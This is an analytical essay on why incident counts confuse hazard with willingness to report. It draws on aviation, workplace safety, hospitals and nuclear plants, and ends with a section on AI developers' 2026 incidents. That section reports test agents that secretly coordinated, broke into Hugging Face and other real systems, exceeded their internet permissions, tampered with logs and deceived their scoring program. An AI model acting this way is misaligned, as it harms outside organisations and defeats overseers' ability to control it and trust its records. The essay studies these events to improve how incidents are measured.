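One of the managers' methods was to choose convenient radar data. Controllers generally had to keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or three miles apart horizontally. The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. A vertical gap of 800 feet on the controller's screen might therefore be 1,100 feet on another sensor. The managers often ignored the sensor the controller had been using and chose one that showed enough separation.

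They also dismissed some events because the controllers and pilots had supposedly coordinated before the aircraft came too close. The recordings showed that the coordination came afterwards.

The facility's quality assurance manager should have caught these mistakes, but he reported to the facility's manager and her assistant, who wrote his performance evaluation and had an interest in a low error count. The managers said they made their decisions by consensus.

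The Inspector General compared the Dallas facility with other radar facilities over four and a half months of 2007. At Dallas, 8 of the 32 events that managers had blamed on pilots (25%) should have counted as controllers' errors, compared with 14 of 533 (3%) at the others. Chance would very rarely produce such a large gap. The misclassifications were also obvious, and the FAA's regional investigators had pointed some of them out to the managers. The Inspector General concluded that the managers had misclassified events intentionally.

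However, the investigation could not establish a specific motive. It found no instructions from senior officials and no evidence that performance pay had contributed. Pay rises depended on the whole FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 national targets, only one of which concerned these errors, so one facility among more than 125 could hardly affect pay. Two managers said they believed their job was to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. Prestige may also have mattered. In August 2007, while the investigation was still under way, the FAA gave the facility a regional award that depended partly on its error count.

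Blaming the pilot also removed an event from the FAA's main measures of danger. *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009), a national audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that followed the Dallas case, found that the FAA rated controllers' errors by how close the aircraft came and had a goal of reducing the worst ones. The agency had no such rating or goal for pilots' errors in the air. The auditors rated 478 pilot errors and estimated that a third would have fallen into the two most serious categories if controllers had caused them.

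The auditors examined 372 events at other facilities and found only three that managers should have classified as controllers' errors. They concluded that the misclassification at Dallas was "not systemic". From their random sample of pilot errors, they estimated that managers outside Dallas had misclassified between one and seven events in this way in fiscal year 2007. This is hard to reconcile with the 14 that the previous investigation found in under five months of the same year, but the two reports may have defined the events differently. By either figure, the problem was much rarer elsewhere than at Dallas.

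The audit is less reassuring about unreported errors, because the auditors sampled events that facilities had already identified. Controllers near airports still had to report most of their own errors. In fiscal year 2003, the FAA's 20 high-altitude centres, which had automatic detection, handled only about a quarter of traffic but recorded 684 errors. The other 504 facilities recorded 501 errors. The centres' error rate per aircraft handled was about four times as high. The work and the separation rules differ, but it would be surprising if controllers near airports really made so many fewer errors.

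The FAA planned to set up regional quality assurance offices to decide whether a pilot or a controller was at fault. This would remove the conflict of interest at Dallas, where managers who wanted a low count also decided what to count. But the offices still couldn't reclassify errors that nobody reported to them.

### Whether injury-free bonuses suppress reports

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had schemes that rewarded workers for low injury rates, for example with a $100 bonus for a year without a reported injury. Some schemes reward a team only if none of its members reports an injury, so a worker who reports one also costs colleagues money.

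GAO had reason to worry about these schemes after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 in March 2005. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The refinery was evidently dangerous while it was paying these bonuses, but this does not show that the bonuses kept workers from reporting risks.

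Few studies have tested whether such bonuses reduce reporting. GAO reviewed 26 American studies of workplace safety published between 2001 and 2011. Six examined incentive schemes, but only two of those tested the effect on reporting, and neither found any effect.

Those null results are weak evidence that the bonuses are harmless. Only one of the two studies was about rewards for low injury rates. It was a survey of nurses in two states, and it relied on their impressions of how often people reported. The other study was about rewards for safe behaviour. Experts told GAO that the question is hard to study because researchers rarely have access to medical records that would reveal unreported injuries.

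Three other studies found that incentive schemes reduced injury rates. If those rates came from workers' own reports, they could have fallen because workers hid injuries rather than because fewer injuries happened. But one of the three found that rewards for safe behaviour reduced the injury rate and rewards for low injury rates did not. This is some evidence against concealment, because the recorded rate should have fallen if rewards for low rates had led many workers to hide their injuries.

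There is better evidence that other unpleasant consequences discourage reporting. In a study cited by GAO, Morantz and Mas found signs that drug tests after accidents at a large retail chain discouraged workers from reporting relatively minor injuries that were easy to hide. Three of the four studies that examined safety culture and reporting found that people reported more where the culture was good, though two of the three shared an author and most of the samples were not random.

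GAO's survey also suggests that customers can create the pressure, as Network Rail did with its contractors. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for their injury rates rewarded workers for low rates, compared with 13% of the others. These requests may have led firms to adopt reward schemes. But large firms were more likely to have a scheme anyway, and customers may have asked them for their rates more often.

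### When managers want more reports

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration prefers employers to reward participation in activities such as identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012). This removes the reason to hide an injury, but if the reward depends on how many hazards or near misses people report, they have a reason to report trivial ones.

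A quota makes the problem worse. If a site has 50 workers and each must file two near-miss reports a month, the site will get 100 reports a month. If only 30 near misses occur, workers have to fill the other 70 reports with things like trailing cables and colleagues without gloves. If the danger doubles and 60 near misses occur, the site will still get 100 reports. The count depends on the size of the workforce and the quota, so it doesn't measure hazard.

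The count is also a weak measure of openness, because a worker who is afraid to admit a mistake can meet the quota by reporting two trailing cables. If a manager needs ten minutes to read each report, the 70 trivial ones in the first month will take nearly 12 hours, which the manager could have spent on the other 30.

Units in Network Rail's league table earned a point for each hazard they removed, and managers suspected one another of manipulating the figures. RSSB heard that one unit had inflated its score by claiming a point for every needle in a collection of hypodermic needles, instead of one point for the whole collection. Network Rail closed this loophole in the 2010/11 table.

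English hospitals had a milder incentive of the same kind, because the National Patient Safety Agency treated a high number of reports as a good sign. A hospital could raise its number by encouraging nurses to report their own mistakes or trivial problems such as missing pillows, and either would make its report rate look equally good.

A scoring system can reward reporting without simply rewarding volume. In 2008/09, a Network Rail unit lost 50 points if a train driver reported a near miss with its track workers and the workers did not. If the workers reported it, the unit gained 100. The workers had good reason to report near misses, since the driver might do so anyway. The flaw was that a unit whose workers had a near miss and reported it scored 100 points more than a unit that had none.

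## Methods for separating hazard from willingness to report

Separating hazard from willingness to report requires an independent check on the reports. Network Rail could penalise a unit whose track workers kept quiet about a near miss because train drivers sometimes reported it instead. An analyst can get a similar check by searching for unreported near misses, comparing two incomplete lists of near misses, or planting fake ones. If none of these is possible, the severity of the existing reports provides some weaker evidence.

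### Searching the records

The most direct method is to take a random sample of the work, search its records for events without looking at the reports, and check how many of those events staff had reported. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) did this for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Five trained nurses read the patients' notes for 18 warning signs, such as a fall, an unexpected death or an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Doctors then examined the 448 sets of notes with at least one sign and judged whether something had gone wrong. The researchers then looked up the same admissions in the hospital's incident reporting system.

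The review found 303 incidents and the reporting system held 54; 33 appeared in both. Care had harmed patients in 110 of the admissions, and the reporting system had recorded six of these (about 5%). The hospital still reported a high number of incidents to the national system, which the National Patient Safety Agency would have taken as a good sign even though almost all the harm was missing from its reports.

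Part of the gap comes from definitions. The review found 127 incidents of kinds that not every hospital asks staff to report, mostly unplanned readmissions, and 44 infections, which some hospitals record in a separate system. Staff had reported none of these. Of the 139 incidents that staff were always supposed to report, they had reported 54 (39%).

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) used a similar method to produce a national estimate in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Doctors had found 302 harmful events in the hospital records of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans. The hospitals answered questions about 293 of these events and had 40 of them in their incident reporting systems, which gives an estimated reporting rate of 14%. They had reports of only two of the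 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

HHS OIG also asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported the rest. In their view, staff probably didn't see 62% of all the events as reportable, for example because the harm was a known side effect or nobody had made an obvious mistake. Another 25% were of a type that staff usually report. If staff had reported all of those, the hospitals would have captured 38% of events instead of 14%. The administrators were explaining two years later why other people hadn't reported, and they may have found it more comfortable to attribute this to misunderstanding than to fear. Still, a reporting fraction from record review reflects noticing, reporting and classification together, so a low fraction doesn't prove that staff are afraid.

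Record review works only if the reviewers find the events. In the English study, reviewers found all six harmful incidents that staff had reported. With so few incidents, reviewers who caught only 80% of harmful incidents would still have had a 26% chance of finding all six. They missed 21 other reported incidents, all minor. This is a serious weakness for studying near misses, because a nurse who stops the wrong drug in time may write nothing in the notes.

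Reviewers also disagree with one another. A second doctor rechecked 90 sets of notes for Sari and colleagues and agreed with the first on 90% of them, but in most of those neither found an incident. At least one doctor found an incident in 32 sets, and they agreed on 23 of these. Reviewing notes is also slow and expensive, according to *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, and reviewers often can't ask the people involved what happened.

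The reporting fraction from one such review may not hold elsewhere, because it can differ greatly even for the same type of event. HHS OIG found that hospital staff had reported every fall in its sample. In the English hospital, staff had reported 25 of the 48 falls in the notes. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of its work on patient harm, includes a 2025 finding that American nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that led to a major injury and a hospital stay.

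Comparisons over time need a consistent definition of a report. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a follow-up published in 2025, examined harm to patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events, or 35%, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. The increase from 14% may not reflect greater willingness to report, because the follow-up also counted other surveillance systems, and hospitals had found most of the 94 events through record reviews or real-time monitoring of patients.

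### Comparing two incomplete lists

Even when both the reports and the search are incomplete, the overlap between them can give an estimate of the total. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff report 60 events in a month. An auditor who hasn't seen the reports searches the system logs and finds 40 events, of which 12 are also among the reports. Staff therefore reported 12 of the auditor's 40 events, or 30%. If they reported 30% of all events, their 60 reports imply 200 events:

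real events = (reports × audit finds) / events in both = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The reports and the audit together contain 88 different events, so by this estimate both missed another 112.

With an overlap of only 12 events, chance could change the estimate considerably. A rough 95% interval for the reporting fraction is 18% to 45%, which would imply about 130 to 330 events. Matching mistakes could also change the estimate, because two people can describe the same event very differently. If the auditor recognised only eight of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 300 events.

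The formula also requires the two sources to be independent, meaning that staff must be equally likely to report the events the auditor finds and the events the auditor misses. Suppose instead that 400 events actually occur, of which 100 trigger an error message and 300 leave nothing in the logs. The error message draws staff's attention, so they report 30% of the events that trigger one and 10% of the others, for a total of 30 + 30 = 60 reports. The auditor finds 40% of the events with an error message and none of the others, for a total of 40. Staff have reported 30% of those 40, or 12.

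These are the same figures as in the first example, so the auditor would again estimate 200 events and a reporting fraction of 30%. There were actually 400 events, and staff reported 15% of them.

If staff are *k* times as likely to report an event that the auditor finds as an event overall, the estimate will be about the real number divided by *k*. Here *k* is 2. *k* will be above 1 when some events are easier for everyone to find, or when the auditor reads the reports before searching. If staff don't bother to report what they know the logs will record, *k* will be below 1 and the estimate will be too high.

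Analysts can't calculate *k* from two lists alone. A third list, such as customer complaints, lets them estimate how each pair of lists is related, but they must then assume how all three are related. Conspicuous events are often easier for everyone to find, so it is usually safer to treat a two-source estimate as a minimum.

Sari and colleagues did not use this method, but it can be applied to their figures. Of the kinds of incident that staff should always have reported, 54 incidents were reported, 118 were found in the notes, and 33 appeared in both. The formula gives a total of 193 incidents and a reporting fraction of 28%, compared with 39% if the two sources together are assumed to have missed nothing.

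Even 28% is probably too high. Staff had reported about half of the falls in the notes but only 2 of the 19 drug problems, and drug problems were also more likely to be missing from the notes. Estimating each type separately and adding the results gives about 220 incidents and a reporting fraction of about 24%. Three types had no reported incidents, so the formula gives no estimate for them, and the total includes only the 26 found in the notes. The separate estimates are imprecise, though. The estimate of about 67 drug problems depends on two matches, and a third would have cut it to 44.

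### Planting test events

An organisation that plants some events itself knows how many it planted, so it can calculate the fraction that staff report without estimating how many they missed. If it plants 100 events and staff report 30 of them, the reporting fraction for planted events is 30%.

Companies do this with simulated phishing. The security team sends staff harmless imitations of fraudulent emails and counts how many they report. Suppose the team sends one to each of 400 randomly chosen employees and 80 of them report it, a reporting fraction of 20%. If staff also report 50 real phishing emails that month, about 250 probably reached them. (These figures are invented too.)

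The team can also see who clicked on the link in the fake email. Suppose 60 people did and six of them reported it, compared with 74 of the 340 who didn't click. The 10% rate among those who clicked is more useful for judging reporting culture, because those six people had to admit a mistake. It still isn't a pure measure of willingness, since some of the other 54 may never have realised that anything was wrong, which the team would have to ask them about.

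To apply the result to real events, the team has to assume that staff notice and report real phishing emails as often as fake ones. If the fake emails are easier to spot, the test will overstate the reporting rate. If staff report only 10% of real phishing emails, their 50 reports would mean that 500 had arrived, not 250. Employees may also recognise a test and report it for the credit, or warn colleagues. Managers who are judged on the results have a reason to tell their teams when a test is coming.

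Phishing is also unusually easy to report. The email comes from a stranger, so an employee who reports it without clicking has no mistake of their own to admit. A nurse who has just given the wrong dose has to admit an error to report it, and hospitals cannot plant wrong doses to test whether nurses report them. A hospital could leave a mislabelled dummy vial in a training room, but that would again test whether people report someone else's mistake.

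### Comparing minor events with serious ones

RSSB inferred that injuries were missing at Network Rail from a shortage of minor injuries relative to major ones. The reasoning behind such a ratio test is that a bruise is easier to hide than a broken leg, so suppression should remove mostly minor events. In symbols, with *R* for the real number of minor events per serious event:

reported ratio = *R* × (reporting fraction for minor events / reporting fraction for serious events)

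Suppose a depot has ten minor injuries for every serious one, and records all of its serious injuries but only 40% of the minor ones. Its reported ratio will be 4 to 1, and an analyst who knows that the real ratio is 10 to 1 can work out that only 40% of minor injuries were recorded. But if the depot also hides 60% of its serious injuries, the reported ratio will be 10 to 1 and the test will not detect the underreporting.

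The analyst also has to know *R*, which depends on the work, so Heinrich's ratio can't serve as a general standard. Most people who slip on the stairs get a bruise, while a fall from a roof is often fatal. A builder who takes on more roofing will therefore have fewer minor injuries per serious one, even if workers report every injury. A company that prevents cuts and sprains but neglects its major hazards will also have a lower ratio, which is dangerous in a different way from hiding injuries.

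The ratio also depends on what people count and how they find it. In the English hospital, reports and record review together found 188 incidents without harm and 136 with harm, or 1.4 to 1. Many near misses would have left no trace in the notes, so this doesn't refute Heinrich. But his ratio is a poor benchmark for underreporting, because measuring the real ratio requires finding the events that nobody reported.

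Chance also makes the ratio of minor to serious injuries harder to interpret at small sites. A site that averages 30 minor injuries and three serious ones a year has about an 18% chance of five or more serious ones in a given year. If it had its usual 30 minor injuries that year, the ratio would fall from 10 to 6 or lower, even if nobody hid any injuries.

A more basic objection is that hospital staff don't seem to report serious harm more reliably than minor events. Sari and colleagues' figures imply that staff had reported 48 of the 188 incidents without harm (26%) but only 6 of the 136 with harm (4%). The reports contained eight harmless incidents for each harmful one, while the real ratio was nearer 1.4 to one. An analyst who took a shortage of minor events as the sign of poor reporting would have concluded that reporting was good.

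HHS OIG likewise found no significant difference between the reporting rates for temporary and more serious harm, and Fierce Healthcare reports the same result for the 2025 follow-up. Perhaps serious harm is not reported more often because a patient's decline can look like part of the illness. The similar rates weaken the case for counting only serious incidents in hospitals, because that method depends on staff recording nearly all of them.

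The mix of reports also varies with who files them. Howell and colleagues found that obstetrics and gynaecology reported the most incidents without harm, after adjustment for other differences, and that doctors had about three times the odds of other staff of reporting a death. A hospital with a large maternity unit could therefore seem more willing to report than one without. Analysts can't easily correct for who reports, because only 16% of the English reports recorded the reporter's job type.

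Even the severity grades are unreliable. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system* covers 3,142 surgical incidents that staff reported at a Scottish teaching hospital between 2004 and 2009. Staff gave 81 of them the highest grade, but 19 of those did not meet its criteria. Correcting the grades raises the ratio of other incidents to the most severe ones from 38:1 to 50:1, although the reported events are the same.

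A ratio test is more convincing when it compares a workplace with itself over a short period in which the work stayed the same, as with Network Rail before and after the summer of 2010.

### Weighting events by risk

Analysts can also weight events instead of counting them all equally. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since it set up its precursor programme. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a committee's 1978 recommendation that the agency analyse the risk of precursors, and to the inquiry after the Three Mile Island accident.

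Each score is a probability of damage to the reactor's core, which analysts calculate with a model of the plant and the ways its safety systems can fail. For an event such as a loss of off-site power, they estimate the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. Suppose a plant, much simpler than a real one, has lost off-site power and one of its two backup generators. The core would be damaged only if the other generator also failed (a 1 in 50 chance) and the operators then failed to restore power in time (a 1 in 100 chance). The event's conditional core damage probability would be 1 in 5,000.

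If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, the analysts estimate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a broken generator raises the risk from 10 to 30 in a million per year and goes unrepaired for three months. The score is a quarter of the extra 20 in a million, or 5 in a million, which is above the usual threshold of one in a million. According to the NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event that scores at least one in 10,000 is an "important" precursor, and an event that scores at least one in 1,000 is "significant" and goes into reports to Congress.

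Weighting reports by risk keeps trivial ones from dominating the total. Suppose a plant has ten events that each score 1 in 100,000, and its staff then report another 100 that each score 1 in 100 million. The number of reports rises from 10 to 110, but the total risk rises by 1%.

The NRC's report for 2024 includes an example of a low score. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant closed the wrong valve in one of the two systems that remove leftover heat from the reactor, while the other was out of service for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later. The agency rated the mistake's safety significance as very low, so it was not a precursor. A simple count would have given it the same weight as a generator that was out of order for three months.

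The analysts also score events regardless of fault. When an NRC review found no performance failure behind a broken diesel generator at the Sequoyah plant, the analysts still analysed the event and counted it as a precursor for both of the plant's reactors. At Dallas, by contrast, managers could remove an event from the FAA's main measures of danger by blaming the pilot.

Some of this advantage disappears when analysts turn the scores back into a count, partly because the threshold for counting events such as reactor shutdowns can differ between plants. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored 6 in a million and did not count as a precursor, because the threshold there was 18 in a million. A loss of off-site power at the South Texas plant four months later scored 4 in a million and did count. Adding up the scores instead avoids this problem.

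However, weighting cannot account for events that nobody recorded. If the two losses of off-site power that dominated the risk from 2015 to 2024 had been missing from the records, the count of precursors would have fallen by only 3%, but the total risk by about 65%. A weighted total is therefore harder than a count to inflate with trivial reports, but hiding a single serious event can reduce it far more. A loss of off-site power is hard to conceal at a nuclear plant, so this problem is small there, but it is large in the hospitals that had no report of 16 of the 18 worst events.

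The scores also depend on the model. Few workplaces have models as detailed as the NRC's reactor models, and even experts can underestimate a danger after it has passed many times without disaster. NASA's engineers would presumably have given each foam strike a low score in the years before Columbia.

The table below lists the factors in the report count that each method isolates.

| Method | What it isolates | What it leaves unknown |
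|---|---|---|
| Record review or other independent detection | The hazard rate for events that leave a trace, and the reporting fraction for those events | Whether staff failed to notice an event, chose not to report it or thought it didn't count |
| Two-source estimation | The hazard rate and the reporting fraction, if the sources are independent | Whether the sources are independent |
| Planted events | The probability of noticing times the probability of reporting, for events like the planted ones | The hazard rate, unless staff treat real events in the same way |
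| Ratio of minor to serious events | The reporting fraction for minor events relative to serious ones, if the real ratio is known | The overall reporting fraction and the hazard rate |
| Risk weighting | None of the factors, though it reduces the effect of trivial reports | The reporting fraction, and so the risk from unrecorded events |

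## What AI developers' incident counts contain

A developer of AI systems can log almost everything its agents do. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) Its incident count still depends on its staff, as a hospital's does, because they have to decide what counts as an incident, look for incidents in the logs and tell the public about them. Companies do each of these differently.

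In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach counts as zero incidents under California's reporting law, one in OpenAI's own account, and about 700 if each participating agent is counted separately.

### What laws and databases include

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists four kinds of event that qualify. Three of them require harm: someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and this leads to death or injury; a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm; or a developer loses control of a model and it kills or injures someone.

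In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody has to be hurt, but deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Before passing the bill, the California Legislature limited some categories to events that result in harm. The first category, for example, would not cover the theft of a model's weights if the thieves had not yet used them to hurt anyone.

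New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

Under the EU AI Act, an event is a "serious incident" only if it leads to actual harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. These rules cover high-risk AI systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) explains that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office through a separate channel, so a European total would have to combine the two.

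Public databases tend to be broader. The table below includes two of them, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which collects AI incidents and controversies. It also includes the definition published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Source | Does an event without harm count? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk |
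| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California |
| EU AI Act | No |
| OECD definition of an incident | No, though the OECD's monitor also tracks hazards |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if harm nearly happened |
| AIAAIC | Yes, if the event could have caused harm and became public |

The same near miss could therefore appear in the AI Incident Database but not in any official count. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that AI has no widely adopted near-miss system like those in older high-risk industries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

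The Hugging Face breach shows how much California's definition leaves out. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Since nobody was hurt, the deception category was the most likely to apply. It arguably did, because outside investigators found that the agents had tried to alter the records of their actions. But the deception was aimed mainly at the program that scored the agents' test, and the state would also have had to conclude that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

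A developer can therefore have an empty official record for a year in which its agents broke into another company. The state may still hear of such events, because the California Legislature also required the office to accept reports from members of the public, though they can report only the breaches they learn about.

### Why public databases partly measure press attention

Most incident databases include only events that have become public. The OECD's monitor collects incidents from news reports. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and publishes a leaderboard of contributors to encourage more submissions. A developer's total therefore depends partly on how much journalists cover the company and how much time a few volunteers have to submit reports.

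Suppose a famous AI developer and an obscure one each have 20 incidents in a year. Journalists write about half of the famous developer's incidents and a tenth of the obscure one's. A database built from news reports will list 10 incidents for the first and two for the second.

Press attention also changes over time. Pustozerova and colleagues chart the incidents in the OECD's monitor and describe attacks and incidents increasing as companies deploy more agents. The growth may well be real, since more agents mean more opportunities for something to go wrong. But journalists who have just covered a dramatic breach will probably look for the next one and report smaller events they once ignored, which then enter the data.

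Openness can also raise a company's total. When a developer announces an incident that nobody outside the company had noticed, reporters cover the announcement and the databases add an entry. If the developer had kept quiet, the incident would not have been counted.

### One incident or 700

The best account of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work.

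On 8 July, OpenAI began cybersecurity tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers.

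Calling this one incident makes sense for someone who wants to count OpenAI's separate failures. The agents shared discoveries and assigned one another work, and many joined because others had already started. Counting them as 700 incidents would be a little like what the Network Rail unit did when it claimed a point for every needle in a collection.

The number of agents that took part still indicates how readily agents join an attack once they find others planning one. About 58% of the agents on the message board took part. But the 700 that did are at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, most of which never used the board. Neither percentage measures the chance that an agent working alone would attack another company.

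An analyst can also learn less from the 700 than from 700 independent events. If the agents had joined independently, chance would typically have moved the total by only about 26 in either direction. But they influenced one another, so the total might have been close to zero if nobody had set up the message board.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counted differently. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into the real systems of three organisations during six test runs. Four of the runs affected the same organisation, and Anthropic counted them as one incident. In another case, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and Anthropic counted this as one incident too.

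Anthropic therefore announced three incidents and OpenAI announced one, though the number of agents in OpenAI's incident was more than 100 times the number of runs in Anthropic's. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the breach, so if it had counted by affected organisation, it could have reported as many as five incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list whether to count one incident or many as an open problem, so each developer can currently decide for itself.

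### How the 2026 intrusions came to light

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own. It published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data had been affected.

On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company. Staff investigating the activity found Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same breach, and OpenAI announced this a day later. OpenAI's monitoring had found the activity on its own network, but the company needed help from Hugging Face, the victim, to find out what its agents had done elsewhere.

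Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Anthropic started searching old test records on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. Without the search, these incidents might never have been counted.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest intrusion in the announced incidents | 11 July | April |
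| Developer recognised what had happened | 20 July | 24 July |
| Public announcement | 21 July | 30 July |
| What led to the discovery | An internal alert and the victim's own investigation | A search of old records after OpenAI's announcement |

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Like Anthropic, Meta made its disclosure in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A chart of announcements would therefore show a sudden rise in incidents in the summer of 2026, although at least one of Anthropic's incidents happened in April.

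The delay between an incident and its announcement has two parts. The time taken to find the incident mostly measures detection, and the time from finding it to announcing it measures willingness to disclose. OpenAI took about nine days to recognise its agents' role and one more to announce it. Anthropic took roughly three months to find its earliest incident and then six days to publish. A regulator who judged developers on the total delay would penalise those that search old records, because such searches find old incidents.

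OpenAI's nine days also depend on where one starts counting. OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes several earlier signs:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
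- On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken over part of an internal system. OpenAI took it offline and fixed some weaknesses, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

People at OpenAI had noticed these precursors, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand how significant the communication between agents was. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response. A company with a culture of reporting small anomalies might have recorded three near misses before the breach, and its count would have looked worse than that of a company that recorded only the breach.

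The same report describes an unrelated training run in May in which agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. Someone counting strictly could list it as a separate incident.

Which count an event enters can also depend on how the developer categorises it. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the model's aims. That is reasonable for much of what happened, because Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access when they did. But in all four runs against one organisation, the model recognised that the system was real and continued. A count of alignment failures could reasonably include those four runs, but it might include none of them if it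 followed Anthropic's description.

### Why a harder search finds more

Anthropic's count of these incidents was zero before 23 July and three a day later. Its models had not become more dangerous in that time. The whole increase came from the search, which found intrusions that had already happened.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the intrusions in six of them. If it had checked a random tenth of the runs instead, it would have had about a 53% chance of missing all six. In that case, it could have truthfully reported reviewing more than 14,000 runs and finding no intrusions. Anyone who used that count to check ratings of developers' risk culture would have given Anthropic a better result because it had searched less.

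Anthropic's search also targeted a particular kind of incident, in which models reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. A developer that reviewed its training runs, or its staff's everyday use of agents, might find other kinds. OpenAI likewise found more affected accounts as its review went on, including a few from tests unrelated to the Hugging Face breach.

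Even a thorough search can miss things. METR had so many long transcripts that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. Its data also omitted a small fraction of the activity related to the attack. The agents under investigation had tampered with the evidence too, and METR found some successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Logs can be used to detect an agent's actions independently only if the agent can't change them. The radar recordings near Dallas could mislead because managers chose which ones to use, but the aircraft couldn't edit them.

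OpenAI also decided which events METR would investigate. The investigation's scope began on 26 June, so it excluded the earlier training incidents. METR has since called for investigators to have much deeper access. According to The Decoder, this would include running automated classifiers over training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred during training. That would come closer to measuring the hazard rate than counting the incidents developers choose to announce.

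### What monitors leave to people

Human reports are still necessary alongside automated monitoring. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

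The researchers attribute the difference partly to the immaturity of the services and their monitoring. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Some failures are also hard for a monitor to recognise. A service that stops responding triggers an alarm, but a fluent, useless answer may go unnoticed until a user complains.

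These were mostly ordinary service failures. Among the serious incidents that the researchers examined closely, about half involved poor performance, 36% involved failed deployments, and the other 14.5% involved invalid model output, including faults in the filters that block harmful content. The 38.3% therefore can't be applied directly to agents that break into other companies. It isn't a reporting fraction either, because the study includes only incidents that a person or a monitor caught. The true share of failures that monitors missed could be higher, since people may have missed some too.

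Monitors can also add false alarms to the count. In the AI services, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, as were 6.6% of those that people reported, or about 9% of all recorded incidents. A developer that makes its monitors more sensitive will catch more real events and probably raise more false alarms, so its count will rise even if its systems are no more dangerous.

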